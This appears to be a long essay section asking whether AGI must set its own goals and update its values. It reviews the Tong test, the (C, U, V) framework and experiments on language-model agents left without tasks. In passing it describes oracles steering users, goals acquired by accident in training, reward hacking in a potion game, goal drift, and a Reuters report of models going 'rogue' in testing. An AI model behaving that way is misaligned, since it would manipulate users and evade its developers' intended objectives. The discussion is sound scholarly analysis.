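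To test values, Peng and colleagues put the agent in a room with a cup at the edge of a table and give it no task. If the agent moves the cup somewhere safer, they count this as a sign that it values safety. They propose five levels of value, from survival needs up to the good of a group, and five levels for each of five abilities: vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning. An agent's result is a list of six levels, one for value and one for each ability.

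The cup test is clever because nobody asks the agent to do anything, but the outcome is hard to interpret. An agent might move the cup because its training included a rule about cups and edges. Another might notice the danger but leave the cup alone because it belongs to someone else. A third might build a tower out of all the cups in the room, which would be a task it set itself but not evidence of safety. The test therefore measures whether an agent acts unprompted on one particular value. Varying the scene would help, because an agent that moves a full glass when a toddler is nearby but ignores an empty plastic cup is probably responding to the risk.

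Peng and colleagues describe giving an AGI a value system, which developers could write by hand or let the system learn from human feedback. They also want separate systems to restrain the tasks it sets itself. Their AGI therefore invents tasks to serve values that people chose for it, and it never has to adopt a new final goal. This is a much weaker sense of "own goals" than the phrase suggests. An agent that abandoned its designers' values for its own would fail their alignment requirement. The institute has since published a more mathematical framework.

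Peng and colleagues judged that the GPT models of 2023 should probably not count as AGI because they did not generate tasks from a value system and were largely confined to language. The second reason is weaker now, since current models work with images and operate computers. Their test platform would also supply modules for abilities a model lacks. A language model could then take the test, but its result would partly reflect the platform, just as scores on ARC-AGI-3 partly reflect the harness.

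### The argument from unforeseen situations

The Tong test rests on an argument that can stand without the simulated rooms:

1. A generally intelligent system must cope with situations that nobody specified in advance.
2. To cope with such situations, a system must set its own tasks.
3. Language models act only on tasks that someone gives them.
4. Language models are therefore not AGI.

The third premise is an empirical question. The first is widely shared, and Chollet built a definition of intelligence around it. It needs to be judged against a human standard, because people also fail in unfamiliar situations, but the larger difficulty is that "cope" has two meanings. It can mean solving a new problem, as when a plumber stops a kind of leak that nobody has seen before, or recognising that there is a problem to solve, as when a tenant notices a damp patch and realises that somebody should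 call a plumber.

The second premise is false for the plumber, because the tenant supplied the task even though the leak was new. The same is true of an agent in an ARC-AGI-3 game. The premise is much more plausible for the tenant, because nobody told the tenant to look for damp patches. A system that could only repair leaks on request would have left this one until the ceiling collapsed.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) uses the term "activation problem" for deciding whether to act at all, and when. In its example, a personal assistant detects three things at once: a critical warning from a system at its user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The work warning should come first, the health alert can wait for a pause, and the assistant can summarise the messages later. If the messages reported that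 one of the children was hurt and on the way to hospital, they should come first. An assistant that interrupted the user three times would fail, even though it had noticed everything. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

People make such judgements all day, and a definition of AGI that covers most human cognitive work should probably include them. This is the best support for the second premise, but it only supports a requirement to invent tasks. The assistant serves its user's interests, which existed before any of the messages arrived. Ferreira doesn't treat the origin of goals as decisive even for autonomy. In Ferreira's scheme, an agent is autonomous if nobody holds a revocable mandate over it, whether or not its goals came from outside.

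Initiative is also easy to add. A harness could send a model a picture of the room every minute and prompt it to check whether anything needs doing. The model would meet Ferreira's requirement for a proactive system, because it would compare what it observed with standing commitments, even though Ferreira lists a schedule among the outside triggers of a reactive system. If it moved the cup at the right moment and otherwise did not disturb the family, it would have shown the judgement that matters. A test of goal generation should separate models that only need a timer from models that could not tell what needed doing even with one, because only the latter lack an ability.

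### An oracle that wants nothing

Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that language models are already AGI, accept the third premise and reject the second. In a passage that a reader quotes on Daily Nous, they concede that present models do not form independent goals or act unprompted as people do. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers accurately but only when asked, and write that such a system "need not initiate goals to count as intelligent". In their view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Johnson also reports their view that growing autonomy does not make a system more intelligent, though it makes careful design more urgent.

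The reader, Will Conner, thinks this argument is too quick. Conner suggests it is plausible that general intelligence requires a system to carry knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. Someone who believes this can accept that the oracle is intelligent but deny that it is generally intelligent, so the example gives them no reason to change their mind. Conner also points out that Chen and colleagues deny that autonomy is part of what intelligence is, while their critics claim only that intelligence requires it. Something can be required without being part of the definition, just as every good human cook is alive even though being alive is not part of what it is to be a good cook.

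Suppose someone describes a new situation to the oracle, such as a village whose well has just run dry, and asks what a sensible person there would try to achieve. If the oracle cannot answer, it does not answer every question accurately, and a test could find this gap in its intelligence. If it answers well, it can work out which goals are worth having and lacks only the disposition to adopt them. That disposition makes a great difference to what the oracle will do, but it is hard to see what cognitive ability it would add. Conner's requirement is convincing as a demand that a system be able to identify good goals, but much less convincing as a demand that it adopt them.

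Google DeepMind researchers also allow for an AGI without goals of its own. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, use "AGI" for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They think a system could in theory reach this level without being an agent. They still expect the most influential systems to be autonomous agents, because human supervision is slow and expensive.

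An oracle may still have goals. Genewein and colleagues point out that an oracle answering questions in a persistent world is already an agent whose actions are pieces of text. If it aims to minimise its prediction errors over time, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable or to steer its users towards easier questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the related problem that a prediction can change what it predicts. If a trusted oracle forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, whereas they may leave their money there if the oracle forecasts that the bank will survive. Either forecast could be correct once made, so accuracy alone would not determine which one the oracle gave.

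The possibility that an oracle would steer its users is a serious safety worry, but it doesn't mean the oracle generates its own goals. Its designers set the aim of accurate prediction, and steering users would be a subgoal of that aim. The oracle therefore still counts against the claim that AGI needs goals of its own, even if it isn't harmless.

### What a bacterium has

Some philosophers set a far higher standard for agency. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, take an agent to be a system that does something by itself according to its own goals or norms, and they derive three conditions from this:

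- Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself, and in doing so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Normativity: the need to sustain itself makes some things good for it and others bad.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. Because it has to keep that process going, sugar is good for it and poison is bad. It changes its own movement to find more sugar. The third condition is separate because a living thing can have its needs met without being the one acting, as when a nurse looks after a hospital patient.

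Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail the first two conditions. People build and maintain the models, which run no risk of falling apart if they answer badly, and training pushes them towards targets that engineers chose. The models partly meet the third condition when a harness feeds their output back to them, because they then shape some of what they respond to next. In support of their view, Barandiaran and Almendros write that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to. This claim looks weaker now, because the model in the document task changed its PDF program after an error message without the user saying anything. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the error message was itself a kind of prompt.

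Even if they are right about agency, little follows about AGI. The bacterium has goals of its own in their sense but is nowhere near generally intelligent, so meeting their conditions is not enough for AGI. They also do not try to show that a system must meet those conditions to solve problems of every kind. The closest they come is remarking that minds arose in nature through the evolution of agency, not through playing chess. This explains why intelligent animals have goals but leaves open whether engineers can produce intelligence another way.

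Barandiaran and Almendros also allow that norms can arise above the level of metabolism. A person is partly a network of habits that sustains itself, and someone who identifies as a philosopher will work hard to write a good paper because of that identity. An agent might come to resemble this if it had years of saved notes that shaped its work and were reshaped by it. Depending on people for electricity would not necessarily rule this out, since the philosopher also depends on people for food.

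### Skill at long tasks

Some people had taken language models as evidence that AI could be very capable without wanting anything. One reply, posted on an online forum, was that the models' lack of apparent desires and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact. To finish a large engineering project, a system has to handle repeated surprises and keep returning to the same goal. A system that does this reliably acts as if it wants to reach that goal, whatever is happening inside it. The post calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense".

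The post illustrates the idea with a blender. Nobody says a blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it spat out the oranges someone had put in, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Chess programs already show a narrow version of this, since they steer towards checkmate however their opponent plays.

The connection is convincing, provided wanting means no more than this. GPT-6 Astra could hardly work alone for days if every obstacle made it switch to a different goal. Akinrele and colleagues describe goal drift as a common failure in which an agent gradually moves away from its intended objective over a long series of interactions. An agent that drifts tends to leave its task unfinished, which also supports the connection. If the argument is sound, an AGI that can complete projects lasting months will look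 as if it wants to complete them, and an oracle without goals could at best advise on such projects.

This claim is about pursuing goals, not generating them. The blender could want apples in the behaviourist sense because its owner had asked for apple juice. The post also claims that a system may learn to pursue targets other than those its developers trained it on, though it acknowledges offering even less argument for this. Evolution selected early humans for leaving descendants, but they came to want good meals and admiring friends, and later humans invented birth control.

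A model that acquired a stray target in this way might pass a test of goal generation, even though no user had requested the goal and it had arisen by accident in training. Developers would try to remove the goal, and nobody would think that acquiring it had made the model more generally intelligent. A threshold that counts such goals is therefore not measuring general intelligence.

### Mice, mathematicians and random lists

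Goal generation is not sufficient for AGI, though few people have claimed that it is. A mouse sets its own goals when it decides to explore a cupboard, build a nest or run from a noise, but it cannot do most of what people mean by general intelligence.

A brilliant mathematician who only follows orders is a problem for the claim that general intelligence requires goal generation. She solves whatever her employer gives her, in any field, then waits for the next assignment, and nobody would call her unintelligent. One reply is that she obeys for reasons of her own, such as loyalty or fear of losing her job, and sets her own goals at home. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats self-directedness as a combination of freedom from outside control and the self-generation of goals, and on this reading she has given up only the first. A stronger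 example is a mathematician who loses all initiative through an injury but keeps her reasoning, memory and ability to learn. She would eat and prove theorems only when told to. Her family would say that something terrible had happened to her, but her colleagues would find her as good at mathematics as before.

The case is less clear outside mathematics. If she were told to run a company, she would have to notice problems nobody had mentioned. If she could do this after a single broad instruction, her intelligence would seem complete. If someone had to point out every problem to her, the injury would have taken away some of her judgement as well as her initiative.

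The third case is a program that picks goals at random. It might draw "count the windows" from a list, or use a language model to write a new goal every hour that no person has thought of. No user supplies these goals, and a few lines of code could produce them. If this counts as goal generation, the requirement is trivial to meet. To exclude the program, a definition must also require that the goals suit the situation, serve some value the system has, and last long enough to guide its behaviour.

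These additions turn the requirement into a test of how well a system chooses goals that suit its situation, which can be scored. Judges could place people and an agent in the same hundred unfamiliar scenes, assign no task, and compare how useful the tasks they set themselves were, without knowing who had set them. Setting sensible tasks would then be one more ability in a performance definition, alongside mathematics and memory. A system could be better or worse at it, and there would be no special reason to make it the boundary of AGI.

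### Changing the final goal

Under the strongest version of this requirement, a system would be AGI only if it could adopt a new final goal. According to a standard argument, a highly capable system would hardly ever do this. Häggström illustrates the argument with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If the AI considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, the only standard it has for comparing the two is the number of paperclips. Switching would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

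In exceptional cases, an AI may have reason to change its own goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy a paperclip-making AI and every paperclip it can find, but promises to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the paperclip maker changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. The paperclip maker works out that accepting would lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) also offers counterexamples to the idea that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, and they too depend on the system's environment.

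If this reasoning is right, requiring AGI to generate new final goals would have an odd result. A system that outperformed every human at every task might not count as AGI, only because its final goals never changed, while an erratic system with much weaker abilities could meet the requirement by switching from one final goal to another.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whose paper Häggström is answering, distinguish instrumental intelligence, which serves whatever goal a system has, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. An AI built to win at Go might work out that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent. It seems arbitrary to them that its thinking should stop just before it sees that killing people is bad or that promises matter.

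Häggström replies that the AI could consider those thoughts as well as anyone. It would reject them if "bad" meant bad for winning at Go, because on that reading they are false. Häggström accepts that the answer could change if some moral truths hold regardless of an agent's goals, which philosophers have long disputed. But both sides agree that a generally intelligent system must be able to reflect on its goals. That ability could reasonably be part of a definition of AGI, and examiners could test it by asking a system to argue against a goal it has been pursuing, whether or not it then gives up that goal.

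### Whether people would pass

People invent tasks all the time, so they pass any test of goal generation that lets them start from values they already have, but they would have more trouble if they had to choose those values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces human values back to natural selection. An animal spits out a bitter berry because animals that swallowed poison left fewer descendants. Its sense of taste now lets it reject poison before being harmed. People didn't choose their dislike of bitterness, their hunger, their fear or much of their wish for company.

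Reasoning alone does not obviously let an agent generate new final goals. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason is the slave of the passions, and that no passion can follow from reason alone. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites this argument in connection with AI. Someone who leaves banking to become a nurse has some reason for preferring her new purpose, perhaps that she cares about sick people or was tired of feeling useless, and she did not choose to care about those things without some earlier motive. Similarly, the paperclip maker could judge a new goal only by its existing goal of making paperclips. Häggström sees a difference in that people often do not know what their final goals are, if they have any. They try out different lives until one seems to fit, and other people easily influence them along the way.

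People's values are shaped by evolution and upbringing, so requiring a system to choose its values without these influences or training would exclude everyone. If people's goals still count as their own, then the fact that developers gave a language model its values is not enough to show that its goals are not its own.

Heylighen offers a better way to distinguish living things from language models. The goals of living things serve their need to keep themselves going, whereas language models work for others and get their goals from users' prompts. Heylighen accepts that models absorb human values from their training text, and that this helps them focus on what is relevant, but says they have no drive of their own to survive, dominate or compete. This difference is a good reason to doubt that a model has interests that someone could harm. It is a weaker reason to deny that a model is intelligent,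 because a doctor's diagnosis is no less intelligent for being made entirely for the patient's benefit.

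## Evidence on whether language models set their own goals

Heylighen holds that language models get all their goals from users' prompts, which implies that a model without a task should have nothing to pursue. When researchers left models without a task, the models usually found something to do. It is harder to establish whether they set a goal of their own.

### Ten cycles without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from four companies in a modified ReAct loop. The loop fed each answer back to the model to start a new cycle instead of stopping, and each run lasted ten cycles. The model could save notes for later cycles and send messages to a human operator, who usually only replied. It could not run code or act on anything outside the system. In the prompt, Szeider told the model that it had no external task and could "do what you want".

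Szeider ran each model three times and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Pattern | What the model did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic production | Set up a project and worked through it in stages | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Methodological self-inquiry | Designed experiments on its own behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Recursive conceptualisation | Wrote philosophy about its own nature | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

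In one of the project runs, o3 began with the way ants mark good routes with scent and proposed an algorithm that also marks bad ones. It wrote a Python script to test the idea. It had no way to run the script, but found four bugs by working through the code in text. In a self-inquiry run, Gemini predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its own notes instead, and wrote up the failed prediction as a discovery.

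Three of the six models each showed a single pattern in all their runs. If each run's pattern were random, in the proportions Szeider found, the chance of three or more models doing this would be about 3 percent, so the pattern probably depends on the model. This figure is rough because Szeider derived the categories from the same 18 runs. The models also chose words with very little randomness, which makes repeated behaviour less surprising, although Grok had one of the lowest randomness settings and still showed all three patterns.

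The human operator's influence is a more serious complication. Opus and Sonnet, which wrote the most about themselves, also sent the operator the most messages, at about eight per run compared with 2.3 for GPT-5 and 0.7 for o3. The operator's replies sometimes changed a run's direction. When the operator told Opus that their exchange was not an infinite game "since I'm mortal", Opus made finitude the theme of its closing reflections. The operator also told Gemini in one run that it had to generate its own goals. Runs with nobody to talk to would show how much of the models' philosophical writing came from these conversations.

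### Three explanations for the same behaviour

A model that starts a project without being given a task might be doing any of three things, and a different control would help test for each.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It generated a goal | Take away the invitation to choose | It still starts something and keeps to it |
| It followed an instruction to choose | Replace "do what you want" with a neutral notice, or with nothing | It does nothing, or waits for a request |
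| It reproduced text about what a free AI would do | Use a neutral persona, with no mention of AI or autonomy | The philosophy about its own nature disappears |

An action can have more than one true explanation. If someone is told to do as she likes for an afternoon and starts building a shed, she has both followed a suggestion and set a goal. The suggestion explains why she is doing something, but not why she chose a shed.

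In Szeider's experiment, the prompt said that the models "must proactively choose what to explore", which is enough to explain why they did anything, but not why o3 chose an ant algorithm and Opus chose philosophy. The prompt also described an autonomous agent that exists in cycles and has lasting memories, which is how a story about an artificial mind might begin. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation and makes no claim that the models are self-aware. This explanation is convincing for Opus. o3's projects look more like a habit of completing tasks, which Szeider also attributes to training, because people don't usually imagine a free AI working on an ant algorithm.

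All 18 runs used the same prompt, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also took place entirely in text, where writing a story about carrying out a project looks much the same as carrying it out. No program ran, so the only possible failures were ones the model wrote itself.

### People and models choosing potions

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 175 people in a game with right and wrong answers. In each round, the player chooses one of six potions, picks two or four ingredients in order, and finds out whether the recipe was correct. After practice with assigned potions, players had 144 rounds in which they could choose any potion. They then took an unannounced test on all the recipes. People got no extra reward for learning the recipes.

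The researchers ran each of five models 50 times and measured how varied the choices were by their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{g=1}^{6} p_g \ln p_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of rounds in which the player chose potion $g$. Entropy is 0 if the player always chooses the same potion, and $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ if the player chooses all six equally often.

| Player | Entropy | Repeated the last potion | Correct when choosing freely | Correct in the test |
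|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |

A player who spread choices evenly over about 5.3 potions would have an entropy of 1.67 ($e^{1.67} \approx 5.3$), while an entropy of 0.12 corresponds to about 1.1 potions. GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it repeatedly, so it did very well until it was tested on the others. In every run, Claude chose the first potion on the list most often, although it hardly ever got a recipe right. Even Centaur, which its developers trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, chose differently from human players.

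Most of these differences remained in the control experiments. Replacing the potions with nonsense words or shortening the history the models could see had little effect on which goals they chose. Telling GPT-5 that it was a student in a psychology study left its entropy at 0.08. A later model, GPT-5.4, played on the same kind of web page as the human players and had an entropy of 0.30. However, step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's entropy to 1.70, about the human level.

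Text about free AI is unlikely to explain these results, because the game never mentions AI and the nonsense version gave similar results. All the players chose because the game asked them to, so the difference is in how they chose. Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's repetition as a form of reward hacking, meaning that it exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. A more charitable reading is that GPT-5 played reasonably, since the prompt described a game about making potions and it reliably made one. People were more inclined to find out how the other potions worked, though the game didn't require it.

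The study is good evidence that several models from 2025 had little of this curiosity. But Gemini's results rule out a general claim about language models, and a menu of six potions cannot show whether a model can invent a goal not on the menu.

### Agents built to invent tasks

Researchers call an agent autotelic if it invents and pursues its own goals. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) tried to build one from Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They added a step to the ReAct loop so that the model wrote its own task before acting, and gave it a notes file that persisted between runs.

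Without a user's request, the model wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs that tested for square numbers. These are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues conclude that the tasks followed patterns in the training data. The model explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to. If it failed to record that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same task again.

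Instruction and imitation together explain nearly all of this agent's behaviour. The harness prompted the model for a task, and the model produced a common one. Because the model was imitating programming exercises rather than stories about free AI, a neutral persona would probably not have changed the result much. The researchers note that the model had probably never been trained to generate tasks, and they expect such training could make agents like this much better at it.

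Some agents that appear to choose their own work are selecting it from a preset list. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that worked overnight without an explicit task after its harness reported that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent chose its jobs from built-in routines for maintenance and self-improvement, under a policy its developers had set. Removing those routines would show whether it could find other work worth doing.

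Agents may not act on their own initiative even when they have the means to. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) ran continuously, had memory and could communicate with others. They could also schedule further work for themselves by adding steps to a file or setting a timer. The researchers saw no such self-directed behaviour unless a human operator had explicitly asked for it, even after they fixed technical problems in the setup. This is only one project, but it suggests caution in interpreting networks of agents, where an observer may see an agent act without seeing the person who told it to. Observers need records of the operators' instructions to distinguish self-directed actions from instructed ones.

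The security incidents of July 2026 included the breach described in Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). According to Kagi News (2026), experts cited by Reuters thought the incidents showed a risk of agents pursuing assigned goals in unexpected ways, not of machines developing a will of their own.

### Thirteen agents on an island

The most informative experiment so far gave the agents a world in which their plans could fail. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent on a simulated island for 30 hours each. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.7 running in the coding harness Claude Code, and it controlled a body through text commands such as "Jump", "Pickup" and "Throw". The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no score and nothing to win.

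The opening message was "Begin". Whenever the model stopped, the harness prompted it to continue "doing whatever you want to do". A persona file described it as curious and easily bored. Every hour the harness restored the island and cleared the model's context, leaving only the files the agent had written.

The agents built towers, climbed, spelled out a name in cubes, bowled with the rock and tested how far they could throw things. One arranged eight cubes in a ring and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Another reviewed its record of 50 juggling catches, found that they had been too quick to be genuine, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Nobody had asked it to juggle or to keep an honest score, so this is a fairly clear case of a model inventing a task and then holding itself to the task's rules.

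Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents did more than replay examples from their training, because they learned things about an island they had never seen. When the researchers later set specific challenges, the experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the highest platform in an hour, compared with 3.5 for new agents. The difference came from their notes. One agent had discovered that throwing the rock hard produces extra cubes, and after the researchers deleted every mention of this, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two. Six agents discovered that throwing an object in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the researchers had not known.

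This is strong evidence of learning, but weaker evidence about where the goals came from. Bowling, basketball and drawing constellations are all familiar from human text, and an agent can learn something new about throwing while playing a game it has read about. The agents did need to work out for themselves how to turn twelve cubes and a rock into a game of bowling.

The experiment also included a control that Szeider's lacked. Five more agents ran without the persona file and with a much shorter system prompt, and they took up about the same range of activities, so the persona was probably not the main cause. The control was incomplete, however, because the other settings stayed the same, including the automatic invitation to continue. The agents also still had a notes template with instructions to record hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them, which may have encouraged some of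 the experiments.

Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did far less with the full persona and the same island, so an invitation alone was not enough to produce this variety. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and these agents spent more time resting or editing files. The agents ran in different coding harnesses, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference.

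Much of the initiative also came from the harness. The model often ended its turn as if it had finished, and in early trials without hourly resets, the agents became less active after a few hours and fell into idle loops. They seem to need an external prompt to look for something to do, but can then find it.

One agent never got onto a platform because its notes contained a false claim that jumping was useless for climbing, and advice against trying it. The agent drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. An observer could easily mistake the effect of the error for a preference for drawing. Cloos and colleagues edited the notes of three other agents, but not this one's. Deleting the false claim would show whether the agent still preferred to draw once it could climb.

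### What a convincing test would measure

Any such test should measure initiative separately from choice. In some runs, the harness would only describe what is happening, without inviting the model to act, and an empty reply would be acceptable. Peng and colleagues' scene with the cup at the edge of a table works this way. Researchers would compare how often the model starts something in these runs with how often it does so in runs that include an invitation.

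It should also measure how far the wording of the prompt determines the goal. Researchers could run the same model many times with each of several prompts, such as one about an autonomous mind, one about an office program with no jobs waiting, and one with no persona at all. If $G$ is the goal the model chooses and $W$ is the prompt, the influence of the wording is

$$I(G;W) = H(G) - H(G \mid W)$$

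$H(G)$ is the entropy of the goals across all runs, and $H(G \mid W)$ is the average entropy among runs with the same prompt. Suppose two prompts are used equally often, and one always leads to philosophy and the other always to programming. Then $H(G) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and $H(G \mid W) = 0$, so the wording accounts for all the variation. If each prompt leads to philosophy half the time and programming the other half, $I(G;W) = 0$ and the wording makes no difference.

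A program that picks goals at random would also score zero, so the test has to check whether a goal guides what the model does afterwards. An experimenter could put an obstacle in the way, or clear the context and leave only the notes, and see whether the model returns to its goal. Removing the notes too would show whether the goal depends on the agent's history or whether the same model would choose it again from scratch. For comparison, the experimenter should assign the same goal to other copies of the model. If they work hard at it but the first model drops it at the first difficulty, choosing the goal probably had little effect on what the first model did.

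More persistence is not always better. Molinaro and colleagues tested a second game, in which players chose a sea animal and tried to fill a net with it while the value of switching to another kept changing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs and filled fewer nets than people did. Tests should therefore include some trials in which giving up is the sensible decision.

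People should take the same test under the same conditions, because a person alone on an island with twelve cubes and no instructions might also draw patterns on the ground or wait for someone to explain what the cubes are for.

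## Value updates as a requirement for AGI

The blogger behind the document task included both goal generation and value updates in the threshold for AGI. An agent could invent a new game every hour for a year without changing its values, so value updates need separate evidence. That evidence is hard to get because behaviour often changes for reasons unrelated to values.

### Four changes that look alike

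Suppose a woman who has always driven to work starts cycling. A simple model of choice helps to separate the possible reasons. It assumes that she picks the action $a$ with the highest expected worth:

$$\mathrm{EU}(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a) \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, v_i(s)$$

Here $P(s \mid a)$ is how likely she thinks outcome $s$ is if she does $a$, each $v_i$ scores the outcome on one of her $k$ values, and $w_i$ is the weight she gives that value.

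| Change | Why she cycles | What changes in the formula | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New belief | She has learned that cycling is ten minutes faster than she thought | $P(s \mid a)$ | Tell her the cycle path has closed for repairs |
| New plan | She has realised that cycling could replace the gym | The actions she considers | Offer an easier way to exercise |
| Different weighting | After a health scare, fitness matters more to her than sleep | The weights $w_i$ | See how much sleep she gives up for other exercise |
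| New value | She has come to care about the air strangers breathe | A new term, $w_{k+1} v_{k+1}$ | Offer a choice that affects only strangers' air |

Anyone watching the road would see the same bicycle in all four cases. A change is a value update only if she weighs her values differently or gains a new one, and only if the change lasts and comes from her own experience or reflection.

Whether a person has gained a new value or changed the weight of an existing one depends partly on how her values are listed. If the list had included clean air from the start with a weight of zero, coming to value clean air would be a change of weight. A definition of AGI that requires new values must therefore specify the list in advance.

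Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separates changes in people's goals from changes in their beliefs about their goals. People often do not know exactly what they want, so what looks like a new value may be a discovery about an old one. But people can also choose to acquire a new value. Bostrom gives the example of someone who does not particularly like children but decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

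### Who makes the change

A user who tells a model to put brevity before detail changes its priorities only while the instruction stays in the text. The blogger's v5.3 prompt, for example, has no effect on sessions that leave it out. Developers can make a much more lasting change by retraining the model, but they, rather than the model, choose what the training rewards.

After a rushed project fails, an agent might also write in its notes that it should care more about accuracy than speed. If nobody asked for the note and the agent follows it for months, this is about as close to a value update as a model with fixed weights can come, although anyone with access to the file could still delete the note.

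In a mixed case, a company could retrain a model every night on the work it did that day, so that the model's experience supplied the material and the company's training rule determined its effect. Peter Kahl, who writes about the conditions for agency, argues that a system can optimise effectively for standards it did not set. The retrained model would probably fail Kahl's test of whether a system sets its own standards. A strict version of the test would exclude people too, since they did not choose most of their values. A fairer test would be whether the system can examine the standards it received and reject some of them.

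### The (C, U, V) framework

Researchers behind the Tong test have made changing values part of their definition of AGI. He, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework*, describe an agent by three components:

- $C$ is its cognitive architecture, the modules that select values and skills, interpret scenes and make plans.
- $U$ is its set of skills, such as recognising objects or understanding language.
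- $V$ is its set of values, each corresponding to a need such as health, wealth or peace.

At any moment the agent is a point in the space of possible combinations of $C$, $U$ and $V$, and its experience over time is a path through that space. The agent represents a scene as a "parse graph", a network of things linked by their relations, such as "the stove heats the pot".

He and colleagues' main example is a hungry agent in a kitchen. One cycle goes roughly like this:

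1. A value selector picks the values that matter now. Here it picks sustenance, though in a very diligent agent it might pick responsibility and leave the meal until the work is done.
2. A skill selector picks skills that could help, such as recognising food, reading a recipe and moving around.
3. The agent uses these skills to build a parse graph of the kitchen as it is.
4. It imagines a future parse graph in which the selected value is higher. It might picture a meal cooked from scratch, or a ready meal hot from the microwave.
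5. The path from the present graph to the future one is its task. It chops the vegetables and boils the water, updating the graph as it goes.
6. It receives two kinds of feedback. A task reward reflects how well it did the job, for example whether it chopped the vegetables evenly. Value feedback reflects what the result did for its needs.

Feedback can lead to all four kinds of change. If the water took longer to boil than expected, the agent gets a new belief. If the cooking went badly, it may plan to use the microwave next time. If healthy meals repeatedly bring good feedback, the value selector may give health more weight. Over a longer period, $V$ itself can expand, which gives the agent new values.

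He et al. arrange values in three levels. $V_0$ covers an individual's own interests, such as safety, comfort and having enough to eat. $V_+$ covers relations with other people, including reputation, belonging and responsibility, and $V_{++}$ covers the good of a group, including democracy and the rule of law. An agent moves up a level once it has sufficiently satisfied the one below. This is doubtful as a general rule about people, because hungry parents feed their children first and poor people campaign for democracy. The framework can allow for such cases through the personal profile that guides each agent's value selector, but this makes the order of the levels less useful for prediction.

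New values can come from within an agent or from imitating more experienced agents, as children imitate their parents. He and colleagues explain imitation better than they explain how values arise from within. The framework does not determine whether a satisfied agent will start to care about its neighbours, become bored or go to sleep.

### When the values stop changing

The "stopping problem" asks where this development ends. He and colleagues name it after the halting problem, the question of whether a computer program will ever finish. An agent's values converge if they approach a fixed limit:

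$$\lim_{t \to \infty} V_t = V_\infty$$

Skills and architecture can converge in the same way. A monkey stops acquiring skills when it reaches the limits of its body and brain. For example, it will never learn to fly, however useful flying would be. Its values stop developing if it sees no point in anything beyond food, safety and reproduction. Its architecture reaches a limit when it can no longer find higher values or new actions to select.

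He and colleagues write the whole process as a differential equation, $\frac{d(C,U,V)}{dt} = \mathrm{Evo}(C,U,V,t)$, and prove results for particular forms of $\mathrm{Evo}$. In the linear case, $\frac{d(C,U,V)}{dt} = A(C,U,V)$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix, the system converges to zero if all the eigenvalues of $A$ are negative. For example, with one value $v$ and the rule $\frac{dv}{dt} = -0.5v$, a starting value of 1 falls to about 0.007 after ten units of time. An agent following such a rule would lose all its skills and values as it settled, so we can learn little from this result about how a real agent's values would mature. Adding a constant term to the equation would let the system settle at a nonzero point.

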